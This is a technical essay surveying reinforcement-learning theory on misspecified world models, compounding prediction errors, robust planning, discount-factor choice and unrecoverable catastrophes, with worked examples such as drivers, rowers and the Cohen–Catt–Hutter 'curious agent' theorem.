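More data can eventually correct a model if the true world is among the candidates. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed what happens to a Bayesian learner when it isn't. As data accumulate, the learner's belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

where P gives the true probabilities and Q the candidate's. The divergence measures how much worse the candidate predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. It takes no account of which predictions matter for a decision.

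Suppose a driver meets one traffic light per trip. Half the lights are red, and his brakes fail on 1% of trips. He considers only two models. Model A is right about the lights but puts the risk of brake failure at 0.1%. Model B is right about the brakes but expects 60% of the lights to be red. Model A's divergence from the true probabilities is 0.014 per trip and model B's is 0.020, so he comes to believe A. After 1,000 trips, the odds typically favour A by about 570 to 1. If an inspection is worth its price whenever the risk is above 0.5%, he will wrongly skip it and tend to become more confident in this choice as he makes more trips.

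The way an agent describes its situation can have the same effect. In another example from Delgrange and colleagues, an agent treats two states as one. It reaches the common state with probability 1 − δ and the rare one with probability δ. One action earns 2 in the common state and loses 2/δ in the rare one. The agent's old policy almost never takes this action, so the two states look alike in its data and merging them seems harmless. If the agent then discovers that the action sometimes earns 2, it may start taking the action in both. With δ = 1%, it gains 2 in 99% of runs and loses 200 in the rest. Its average return is only slightly below zero, at −0.02, but if the loss of 200 represents a crash, the agent now crashes in one run out of 100.

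So far the data have not depended on what the agent believes. In most decision problems they do, because beliefs determine actions and actions determine what the agent observes. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo describe where this process can come to rest in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Their equilibrium consists of a policy, a belief, and a long-run distribution of states and actions that satisfy three conditions:

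1. The policy is optimal if the belief is true.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to candidate models with the smallest divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent encounters each state and action.
3. The distribution is the one that the policy produces in the real world.

They also give conditions under which a Bayesian agent whose behaviour settles down will end up in such an equilibrium.

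Suppose a driver skids on 1% of trips when he drives slowly and on 10% when he drives fast. He assumes that speed has no effect on skidding, so all his candidate models have a single skid rate for both speeds. As far as he can tell, driving fast saves time and adds no risk. He always drives fast, skids on 10% of trips and concludes that the rate is 10%. His belief fits his experience perfectly, and he has no reason to slow down.

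Occasional experiments would not help him. If he drove slowly on a fifth of his trips, his estimate would fall to 8.2%, but he would still apply it to both speeds. If he estimated a separate rate for each speed, he would soon notice the difference. His problem is that he considers only models in which the rate is the same at both speeds. He could discover this only by checking his predictions separately for slow and fast trips, and he has no reason to do that while he believes speed doesn't affect the rate.

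### Compounding errors in a small video game

Erik Talvitie studied how a limited model class affects planning in a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for each hit, plus 10 more for a bullseye. In one version, the bullseyes move from side to side. The model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of the current one, so when a bullseye is in the middle of its target, the model can't predict which way it will move. It can predict everything else perfectly.

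A wrongly drawn bullseye matters even though the program could still earn points by hitting the targets anywhere. To look more than one step ahead, the program has to feed its own predictions back into the model, and the wrong bullseye produces a screen that never occurs in the real game. The model has not learned what follows from such a screen, so its next prediction contains more errors, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) found that even the model with the smallest possible one-step error was useless for looking further ahead.

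His remedy was to train the model to correct its own errors. The program runs the game and the model side by side with the same actions, and the model learns to predict the next real screen from the flawed screen it has just produced. For each action, the planner simulated 50 random continuations of 15 steps in the model, then took the action with the best average result. Averaged over 50 trials, this planner reached a good policy with the self-correcting model but failed with the ordinary one. When the bullseyes stood still, which made a perfect model possible, ordinary training did better.

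Talvitie's guarantee for this method requires a world without chance, a limit that matters for rare accidents. With chance, two runs with the same actions may differ even if the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads in the game and tails in the model, the training treats the difference as an error. Luo and colleagues describe another approach, which predicts several steps at once from the current state and a list of actions. This avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but the function is harder to learn.

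A flawed model can also mislead a planner that knows the exact scoring rules. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) had the model predict each pixel from a narrower patch of the screen, so that it could no longer correctly draw the explosion that follows a hit. The scoring rule, which awarded points for explosions, was correct on every screen of the real game but gave nothing for the model's garbled explosions, so a plan that hit a target looked worthless. Planning with this rule failed even when the model had learned to correct its own errors. When the program instead learned to pair each flawed screen with the reward the real game gave at that moment, it did about as well as a planner with a perfect model.

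Talvitie's experiments concern missed points, but a missed penalty would work the same way. If a rule recognises every real crash but not the distorted crashes that the model produces, a planner will assign no penalty to plans that end in those distorted crashes. A designer who tests the rule only on real records will not find the fault.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

An agent that does not trust its model can plan for a whole set of models and assume that the worst of them is true. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out this approach for MDPs in 2005. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions. The agent then solves

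V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ · min Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the reward for the step, the sum runs over all next states s′ and the minimum is over all P in U(s, a). If the true distributions lie in these sets, the policy earns at least V(s) in the real world. A planner that searches for optimistic errors will find fewer of them, because a plan now looks good only if it does well in every model in the set. In Delgrange and colleagues' example, a set wide enough to reflect how little the agent knows about the bad region would include negative rewards for going there, and the agent would stay away.

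Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that for suitable sets of distributions, finding the worst one at each step adds little computation to ordinary planning. The larger drawback is lower performance. For example, suppose a car can brake at 1 to 5 m/s², depending on the road, and its driver can see 60 m ahead and reacts instantly. He can safely drive at 24.5 m/s on a dry road. To be safe on every road in the set, he has to stay below 11 m/s, even when the road is dry.

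The method can also greatly exaggerate a danger, because it chooses the worst case for each state independently. Suppose a route crosses 50 bridges, exactly one of which is weak and has a 10% chance of collapsing under the car. The trip is fatal 10% of the time. But the driver does not know which bridge is weak, so the set of possible collapse probabilities for each bridge includes 10%. The robust calculation treats all 50 as weak and puts the risk at 99.5%. Linking the bridges in one set, so that only one can be weak, would avoid this, but Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that planning with arbitrary linked sets is NP-hard.

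A set that allows the same total variation error everywhere does little to help an agent avoid catastrophe, because the worst distribution in it moves a probability of ε to the catastrophic state at every step. At ε = 0.001, every plan that was safe in the original model now has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, whether the car drives at full speed or stays parked. The sets have to be narrower where the agent has better evidence, and some learning agents narrow them as they gather more. Classical methods for safe policy improvement use robust MDPs in this way, but they need an error bound for every state and action, which Delgrange and colleagues consider intractable for problems with high-dimensional inputs such as images.

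### Prediction and success in recent world models

Since the early 2020s, researchers have built world models from large neural networks, including language models that predict in words what an action will do. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's results improve when its world model predicts more accurately. In their system, WorldEvolver, a language model proposes an action and a world model predicts what the agent will observe next. The agent sees this prediction only if the world model assigned it a high enough probability, and can then revise its proposed action. The system stores past actions and their results, and turns wrong predictions into written rules for later use, without retraining either model.

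They tested it on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 90 school science tasks in ScienceWorld, both text-based environments. A task counted as solved if the agent completed it in any of five attempts of up to 30 steps. They measured prediction separately, on 195 recorded runs from each environment. For comparison, they tested RAWM-φ, which looks up similar cases in a fixed library, and ITP-I, which imagines a variable number of steps ahead. In the table, Gemma-4-26B is both agent and world model, and the agent uses ReAct, a common method of alternating between reasoning and acting.

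| World model | ALFWorld: exact predictions | ALFWorld: tasks solved | ScienceWorld: exact predictions | ScienceWorld: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.9% | – | 44.4% |
| ITP-I | 1.5% | 25.4% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| RAWM-φ | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.9% | 43.3% |
| WorldEvolver | 52.9% | 26.1% | 51.6% | 52.2% |

WorldEvolver predicted far better than the other world models, but in ALFWorld agents using it solved only three more tasks than agents with no world model. In the same environment, RAWM-φ predicted much better than ITP-I, but agents using it solved four fewer tasks. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In ScienceWorld, agents using WorldEvolver solved seven more tasks than agents with no world model.

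With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the benefit was less clear. Compared with using no world model, WorldEvolver raised the success rate in two of four combinations of environment and agent and lowered it in the other two, with overlapping confidence intervals in all four. The other two world models lowered the success rate in every combination, in one case from 50.0% to 30.6%, so a capable agent can apparently do worse with bad predictions than with none.

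In another test, Zhang and colleagues erased the system's memory at intervals. In ScienceWorld, the share of exact predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the share of solved tasks fell by only about one percentage point. This is partly because the agent kept its memory through all five attempts at the same task. They also point out that a wrong prediction affects success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent cannot correct.

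In these environments, the agent can correct most mistakes and start again after a failure. The ReAct agent, with its memory erased before each task, solved 23.3% of the ScienceWorld tasks on the first attempt and 45.6% within five attempts. The small effect of prediction errors in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about their effect where a single mistake cannot be undone, and the experiment did not measure safety.

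Few studies follow an error all the way from prediction to consequence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 163 works on the safety of learned world models in *Towards Safe World Models* and called this scarcity a main limitation of the evidence. They distinguish measurements of the model, the resulting plans, the agent's behaviour and long-term operation, and warn that a good result at one level does not establish a good result at another. For example, predictions can become better calibrated without making the resulting plans safer, and an agent can complete a test without a collision even if its model misses some hazards.

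To connect prediction with behaviour, they propose looking for "decision-critical" errors, meaning those whose correction would change which plans count as feasible, which plan looks safest, which action the agent chooses or how large its safety margin appears. The driver who believed that his brakes could slow the car at 5 m/s², when the true figure was 4, had the same model error everywhere on the road. At 20 m/s, the error made no difference 100 m from the obstacle, where he could still wait by either figure, or at 30 m, where he could no longer stop by either. It mattered only between 40 and 50 m, where he would wrongly conclude that he could still stop. An average over the whole road would mostly reflect places where the error was harmless.

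## When a shorter planning horizon gives better decisions: 2015 to 2026

Because the simulation lemma's bound grows quickly with the horizon, an agent with a poor model might do better by planning less far ahead. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this advice to work by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer in 2009. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why the advice works when the agent has estimated its model from little data.

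The problem fixes one discount factor, γ_eval, which determines how much future rewards count, but the planner can use a lower one, γ. The agent estimates a model by counting observed transitions, finds the best policy for that model at γ, and then follows it in the real world, where γ_eval applies. Its planning loss is the largest gap in value, across all states, between the best policy for the real world and the policy it follows.

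### Why a longer horizon overfits

Jiang and colleagues hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that are optimal under at least one transition rule. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), the policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the set gains policies and loses none. With S states and A actions, the set eventually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, provided the highest reward is not available in every state. With 10 states and two actions, the set grows from one policy to at least 256 out of 1,024.

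The proof that no policy leaves the set as the discount factor rises starts with a world in which some policy is optimal at the lower discount factor. It then slows that world down by adding a fixed chance that nothing changes at each step, chosen to offset the longer horizon exactly. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99, for example, requires a chance of about 91%. Every policy's value is then ten times as high as before, so the same policy is still optimal.

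A planner that chooses among more policies is more likely to find one that looks good only because of chance errors in the model. Statisticians call this overfitting. If the agent has n samples of every action in every state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − p its planning loss is at most

R_max · [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2SA|Π|/p)/2n)

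where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The part in square brackets is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The rest is the cost of the estimated model, which rises with γ and falls with more data.

The bound correctly favors shorter horizons when data is scarce, but its guarantees are very weak. In an example with 10 states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, R_max = 1, p = 5% and the full count of 1,024 policies, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 10 steps with 10,000 samples of every action in every state. With a million samples, the best horizon is about 96 steps. But the bound only guarantees that the loss is at most 95 out of a possible 100 in the first case and 52 in the second, so the case for shorter horizons depends mainly on experiments.

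### Experiments with random worlds

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action in each state could lead to five of the states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 short runs, each with 10 random actions. They planned with 11 values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss at γ_eval = 0.99.

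The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps in a problem whose true horizon is 100. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly all individual MDPs. In a related test, the researchers measured each policy in the model used to plan it. Longer horizons always looked better in that model, but in the real MDP the loss fell and then rose as γ increased.

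A planner can face the same trade-off when its model is accurate but it has time for only a limited number of simulations. In RockSample, a standard partially observable test problem, the UCT search algorithm always earned the most reward when its search was limited to an intermediate depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and 100,000.

In practice, nobody knows the best γ beforehand. Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, fitting a model to two thirds of the data and testing the resulting policies in a model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, although they warn that a model fitted to little data contains too little randomness and can therefore make short-sighted policies look better than they are. *POMRL* (2022) found that prior knowledge of the transition rule also lengthens the best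 horizon, so an agent that has learned from related tasks can benefit from planning further ahead.

These random worlds are unusually favorable to short horizons. Every action can lead to half of all the states, so the effects of a bad decision soon fade, and no single state is inescapable. An untried action also does little harm. The model assigned it a reward of 0.5 and treated every next state as equally likely, which is a reasonable guess in such a world. In a world with cliffs, the same guess would make an untried step off a cliff look like any other step. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* likewise connects the benefit of lower discount factors to worlds where the effects of the starting point fade quickly, and notes that lower discount factors have done harm in other settings.

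### How much the agent's actions matter

How much a short horizon costs depends on what the agent could have achieved with a longer one. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied this for accurate models. Two of their measures are important here:

- Action variation, δ, is the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the next-state distribution in any state. It is 0 if actions have no effect on what happens next. (They use the sum of absolute differences. Here δ is half of that, the total variation distance, so its maximum is 1.)
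- Value variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy for the planner's γ. It is at most R_max/(1 − γ).

With an accurate model, the loss from planning at γ instead of γ_eval is at most

κ · (γ_eval − γ)/(1 − γ_eval) · f(δ), where f(δ) = δ/[1 − γ_eval(1 − δ)]

If either κ or δ is 0, planning with a short horizon loses no value. A catastrophic state pushes κ towards its maximum, because an agent in that state can no longer earn any of the reward available from other states. If actions also have full control over the next state, δ = 1 and the formula gives the same loss as the 2015 bound, which is 90 out of 100 for γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99.

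Planning over a short horizon can lead to large losses even when action variation is low. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step if it works carefully and 1 if it works fast, but working fast carries a 1% risk of death at each step. The two actions' chances of death differ by only 0.01, so action variation is low. If the agent plans with γ = 0.9, working fast has a value of 9.2 and working carefully 9.0, so it works fast, even though its model is perfect. At γ_eval = 0.99, the values are 50.3 and 90, so it loses 39.7, close to the 41.5 that the bound allows. It also has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, while a careful agent always survives.

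### Joining horizon, model error and control

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, combine these measures with an imperfect model. For γ_eval they use the Blackwell discount factor γ_B, the level above which a further increase no longer changes the optimal policy. One exists for every finite MDP, as David Blackwell's work of 1962 implies. An agent with a perfect model therefore gains nothing by planning at a discount factor above γ_B. For planning below it, they prove that the loss is at most

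κ · (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) · [f(δ) + f(δ̂)] + ε̂ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)

Here f uses γ_B, and δ covers only the states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions. δ̂ is the same measure for the states where model error changes the short-horizon policy's choice. ε̂ is the value lost to model error, measured at the planner's own γ.

Suppose γ_B is 0.99, the maximum reward is 1 and the model error is 0.001. By the simulation lemma, this error can cause a loss of up to 19.8 when planning at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, ε̂ is at most 0.18, and the bound multiplies it by 10, so the last term is at most 1.8. The shorter horizon therefore removes most of the possible loss from model error. But in a world with full control and a catastrophic state, the other two terms can be 90 each, so the bound guarantees nothing.

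Lefebvre and Durand acknowledge that their bound is loose. One step of the proof uses only the largest gap between any two states' values and ignores how likely those states are. Another step loses some precision to isolate ε̂. The bound improves on the 2015 result only when ε̂ is small enough, because the new bound multiplies ε̂ and the older one does not. Calculating the bound requires knowing the true MDP, so they offer it as a guide to choosing γ rather than a method for doing so.

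### What partial observation does to control

They also prove that hiding the state from an agent never increases action variation. An agent that doesn't know its state can predict only an average of what its action would do in each possible state, and differences between actions can cancel in that average. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows where the tiger is can choose whether to meet it, so the two doors differ by 1. After one signal that is right 85% of the time, they differ by 0.7. Before any signal, they don't differ, because each door is fatal half the time.

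Value variation usually falls too, but the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee includes a factor for how much two beliefs can differ, which Lefebvre and Durand say is often at its maximum. It also includes a term for how much worse the agent does than one that sees the state, and value variation can rise if that term is large.

They tested the theory on 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions, where each action could lead to three states. They varied how much the agent could observe by grouping the 10 states into 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. With fewer observations, γ_B tended to be lower and a short horizon hurt performance less. With a single observation, γ = 0 was already optimal, because the agent's situation always looked the same and its actions differed only in immediate reward.

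The experiment compares each agent with the best policy available to an agent with the same limited observations. A blind agent loses nothing by using a short horizon because a long one would not help it either, but this does not make it any safer. The agents also act only on their latest observation, so they cannot gather information over several steps, which is one reason to plan further ahead when the state is hidden.

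In the tiger problem, partial observation makes a short planning horizon more dangerous. Listening gives a reward of −1 now but improves later choices. An agent that plays once and counts only immediate rewards (γ = 0) still listens at first, because opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. Once it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, opening the other door has an expected reward of 6.7, so it does so, with a 3.0% chance of meeting the tiger. An agent that counts later rewards in full listens until the difference is three, which reduces that chance to 0.55%.

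Lefebvre and Durand's other experiment used CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step until the episode ends, up to 500 steps, so its total reward measures how long it survives. They trained 10 PPO agents for each combination of five discount factors (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98) and three standard deviations of sensor noise (0, 0.1 and 1). They then ran each of the 150 agents from 100 new starting points.

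Without noise, the highest discount factor, and so the longest horizon, gave the best results. With a noise level of 0.1, some agents with shorter horizons did better than those with the longest, and with a noise level of 1, none of the agents learned the task. So a shorter horizon can lengthen survival under moderate noise, at least when failure is close and training can restart after it. But the agents were trained with PPO, which learns without a world model, so the experiment does not show how horizon and model error interact.

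### Whether prediction error must grow with the horizon

The usual argument for short horizons assumes that predictions become less useful the further ahead they go. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that, without discounting, a model error of ε can distort a policy's total reward over H steps by up to ε · R_max · H(H − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. For small errors, the distortion comes close to this limit in a pair of worlds like Lobel and Parr's, which differ only in a small, constant risk of catastrophe.

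A shorter planning horizon reduces the effect of a catastrophe that exists only in the agent's model, but the agent cannot foresee a real catastrophe that its model omits, whatever the horizon.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, reach a different result for discounted rewards. Their agent receives a forecast every K steps of how chance will turn out over the next K steps, for instance whether a bend will be icy today. It sees its state at every step, and beyond the forecast it relies on long-run averages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the forecasts cover every action, its loss against an agent that knows the whole future is at most

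γ^K/(1 − γ) + Σⱼ γ^(j+1) εⱼ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ^K)], summed over j from 0 to K − 1

εⱼ is the expected error of the forecast for step j of the block, measured as the largest sum of absolute differences for any state and action. If every εⱼ equals ε, the second term is γε/(1 − γ)², whatever the value of K. A shorter forecast does not reduce this loss, because the next forecast follows immediately and contains errors of the same size. Lu and colleagues also prove that no bound can improve on the dependence on K or on ε by more than a constant factor in general.

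The result changes if distant forecasts are less accurate than near ones. The table shows the formula's results at γ = 0.99, first with an error of 0.0001 at every step and then with an error that starts at 0.0001 and grows by 0.0001 per step.

| Forecast length K | Loss from events beyond the forecast | Loss from constant error | Loss from growing error | Total with growing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
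| 10 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 1.0 | 41.8 | 78.4 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 68.4 | 81.8 |
| 400 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 93.6 |

A longer forecast is always better if prediction error stays constant, but if the error grows with the horizon, the best of these lengths is 100 steps. Error does not have to grow this way, but it usually does in programs that feed their own predictions back into a model.

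Lu and colleagues also assume that forecasts are correct on average. If a bend is icy on 10% of days, the forecast probabilities must average 10%. By error, they mean a vague forecast, and an agent that uses a vague forecast optimally never does worse than it would with no forecast. A model that gives ice zero probability every day violates this assumption, and the bound does not cover the harm it can do.

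An agent can vary its planning horizon when its model is accurate in some places and poor in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) train an agent to predict how much model error will accumulate from each state. The agent gives less weight to long predictions where it expects more error. In a four-room maze where the model was perfect for three rooms and completely wrong for the fourth, this agent did better than agents that used a fixed horizon or learned without a model.

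At the end of each prediction, the agent adds a learned estimate of the value of the state it expects to reach. If this estimate is right, the agent can recognise a dead end even when it looks only a few steps ahead. But it learns both the value estimates and the model errors from steps it has already taken, and it may not have taken any near a fatal state.

### When the catastrophe is far away

An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to a distant catastrophe, even one it predicts perfectly. A catastrophe 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.6 at γ = 0.99.

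Suppose a rower reaches a fork in a river. On the calm branch, he earns 0.9 for the first step and 1 for every later step. On the other branch, he earns 1 per step for 50 steps and then goes over a waterfall, because the banks are too steep for him to land. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, he loses 0.05 in discounted future reward by going over the waterfall, less than the extra 0.1 he earns on the first step, so he takes the fatal branch. At γ = 0.99, he would lose 60.5, so he takes the calm branch.

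The distance to the waterfall is harmful only because he cannot turn back. If he could land until five steps before the fall, he would do so even at γ = 0.9, because by then the fall would cost 5.9. In general, a rower who gains g by entering a dead end will enter it if

g > γ^L/(1 − γ)

where L is the number of steps from entering the dead end to the catastrophe. For g = 0.1, he enters if L is at least 44 at γ = 0.9, or at least 688 at γ = 0.99.

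A shorter horizon can hide such a dead end and still improve average reward. Suppose that on ordinary trips the rower's poor model makes him lose 5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 but only 2 at γ = 0.9, and that one trip in 100 includes the fatal fork. With the longer horizon, he avoids the waterfall and loses 5 on average. With the shorter one, he loses 60.4 at the fork, but his average loss is only 2.6. The shorter horizon has the better average as long as fewer than about 5% of trips include the fork. Cross-validation on average reward would therefore select it, even though he dies every time he reaches the fork. If his records contained no trip past the fork, no method of choosing γ from those records could detect the danger.

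None of these theorems rules this out for a substantially shorter horizon. At γ = 0.9, the 2015 bound allows a loss of at least 90, which is more than the 60.4 the rower loses. A useful guarantee of survival would need a much smaller bound. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step while alive and 0 afterwards, and would never die under the best policy. A loss of at most 1 out of 100 would then limit the chance of death within 50 steps to about 1.7%. But the bound can be that low only if the model is almost perfect and the planner's effective horizon is at least 99 steps, compared with the true 100.

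Planning at or above the Blackwell discount factor, γ_B, would protect an agent with a perfect model from this mistake. At the fork, γ_B is about 0.91, so the rower at 0.9 is only slightly too short-sighted. If the waterfall were 500 steps away, γ_B would be about 0.987. Lefebvre and Durand note that a handful of states can make γ_B very high, and a single dead end can do so even if the agent almost never goes near it. The agent would need to know about the dead end already to calculate a discount factor high enough to avoid it.

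An agent can instead use a short horizon for ordinary rewards and check the risk of death separately, without discounting. That check relies on the same model over many steps. At a model error of 0.001, a plan that looks perfectly safe may fail up to 39% of the time over 500 steps. A backup such as full braking reduces the number of steps the check must cover. For the car that stops within 41 steps, the chance of failure is at most 4.0% per check.

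## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone: 2015 to 2021

A rower with no record of a trip past a fork can find out what lies beyond it by going there. Most learning theory assumes that he can always come back, usually in the form of ergodicity, which means that from every state some policy reaches every other state with probability 1. An agent that makes a mistake in an ergodic world loses only the time it needs to recover.

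Regret depends on that time. The diameter D is the longest expected time an agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites the standard lower limit for MDPs, which is that every learning algorithm has a worst-case regret at least proportional to √(DSAT), with S states, A actions and T steps. If D is 100 times as long, this minimum is ten times as high, but the regret per step can still fall towards zero as T grows. In a world with a trap, D is infinite because no route leads out, and the regret per step may never fall.

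### Two environments that no policy can handle

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why. It consists of two environments in which only the first action matters:

| First action | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 at every step | 0 at every step |
| Y | 0 at every step | 1 at every step |

Let p be the probability that a policy starts with X. In environment 1, the best policy earns T over T steps and this one earns pT on average, so its regret is (1 − p)T. In environment 2, its regret is pT. The two regrets add to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. This holds for every policy, because p can be any number from 0 to 1 and the agent's later actions have no effect. More steps don't help, since the regret grows in proportion to T.

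If the agent could choose again at every step, it would start out just as ignorant, but it would see its first reward, switch if necessary and lose at most 1 in total.

The odds of survival can also get worse with repetition. Suppose an agent has to open 50 doors in a row, each with ten identical handles, one of which is fatal. Averaged over all the ways of placing the fatal handles, every policy survives with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Every policy therefore has at least one placement where its chance of survival is no higher than that.

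Prior information can improve these odds. An agent that believes with 99.9% probability that it is in environment 1 will choose X. How often it is wrong depends on where that belief comes from, and if the belief is well founded, it will be wrong one time in 1,000.

### Bayesian mixtures and AIXI

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of candidate environments ν and gives each a prior weight w(ν). Its overall prediction is the weighted average, called a mixture:

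ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

After a history h, the weight of each candidate becomes w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h), so candidates that predicted the history well gain weight. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most general version of this agent, AIXI, in 2000. Its candidates include every environment that a computer program can simulate, and each gets a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard. If the real world is computable, AIXI's prior gives it positive probability, a condition known as a grain of truth, and AIXI avoids the problem of the driver who considered only two models, both wrong.

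Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if a single policy's average reward approaches the optimum in every candidate environment, a Bayesian agent's does too. The Bayesian agent maximizes the weighted average of rewards across these environments, so its shortfall from the optimum in an environment of weight w is at most the other policy's weighted average shortfall divided by w. For example, if the other policy falls short by at most 0.001 per step in every environment, the Bayesian agent falls short by at most 0.1 per step in an environment with a weight of 1%.

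Ergodic MDPs allow such a policy, but the two environments in the table do not. AIXI's candidate environments include both, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, whatever AIXI's first action is, there is a computable environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.

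### Optimality from inside a trap

Since no agent can do well from the start in every environment, theorists looked for a weaker standard. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It requires that, in every environment of the class,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the agent's history h gets longer. V(h) is the value of the agent's policy after that history, and V*(h) is the best value that any policy could still achieve after it. (From here on, values are scaled so that the maximum reward forever has a value of 1.) In the strong version, the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, its average over time does.

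The history has to be the agent's own, because comparing the agent with the best policy from the start would bring back the two-environment problem. But the standard then doesn't penalize an agent for having entered a trap, so an agent at the bottom of a cliff can still count as performing perfectly. If an agent chooses X in environment 2, its regret grows by 1 at every step, yet from the second step on it achieves the best value still attainable, which is 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent of this kind as asymptotically optimal "but not very useful". Leike and Hutter note that an agent could meet the weak version of the standard by deliberately entering traps, since the best policy inside a trap is often simple.

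Thompson sampling meets a version of this standard. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the remaining discounted reward, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. To show that regret grows more slowly than T, they also had to assume recoverability, which excludes mistakes that do lasting damage.

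The method can be dangerous without that assumption. Suppose a rower thinks an unexplored branch of the river has a 5% chance of being full of fish and a 95% chance of having a waterfall. Each time he samples, he has a 5% chance of taking the branch. If nothing he sees elsewhere changes his mind, he has about a 92% chance of taking it within 50 samples.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

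Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this danger affects every agent that meets the standard in all computable environments. Their main theorem concerns strong asymptotic optimality. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever.

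Under the No Heaven assumption, the theorem states that, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible unless some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often in which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause the event with a probability of at least ε. An agent that is never destroyed must therefore reach a time after which it has no such opportunity to destroy itself, and Cohen and his co-authors then call it incapacitated.

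The proof is easiest to follow for a robot that keeps passing a cliff and can jump off it in a single action:

1. Suppose the robot passes the cliff infinitely often but jumps only n times, where n may be 0.
2. Construct a second environment that is identical to the true one until the robot jumps for the (n + 1)th time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal there too.
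3. The robot never makes that jump, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, jumping has a value of 1 whenever it passes the cliff, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by a margin that does not vanish. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.
4. The robot must therefore jump infinitely often if it keeps passing the cliff. For a plan of several steps, the proof first shows that the robot takes the first step infinitely often, then the first two, and so on.
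5. If each attempt is fatal with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero.

The theorem gives no limit on how long the robot may wait between jumps, so destruction could be very far off.

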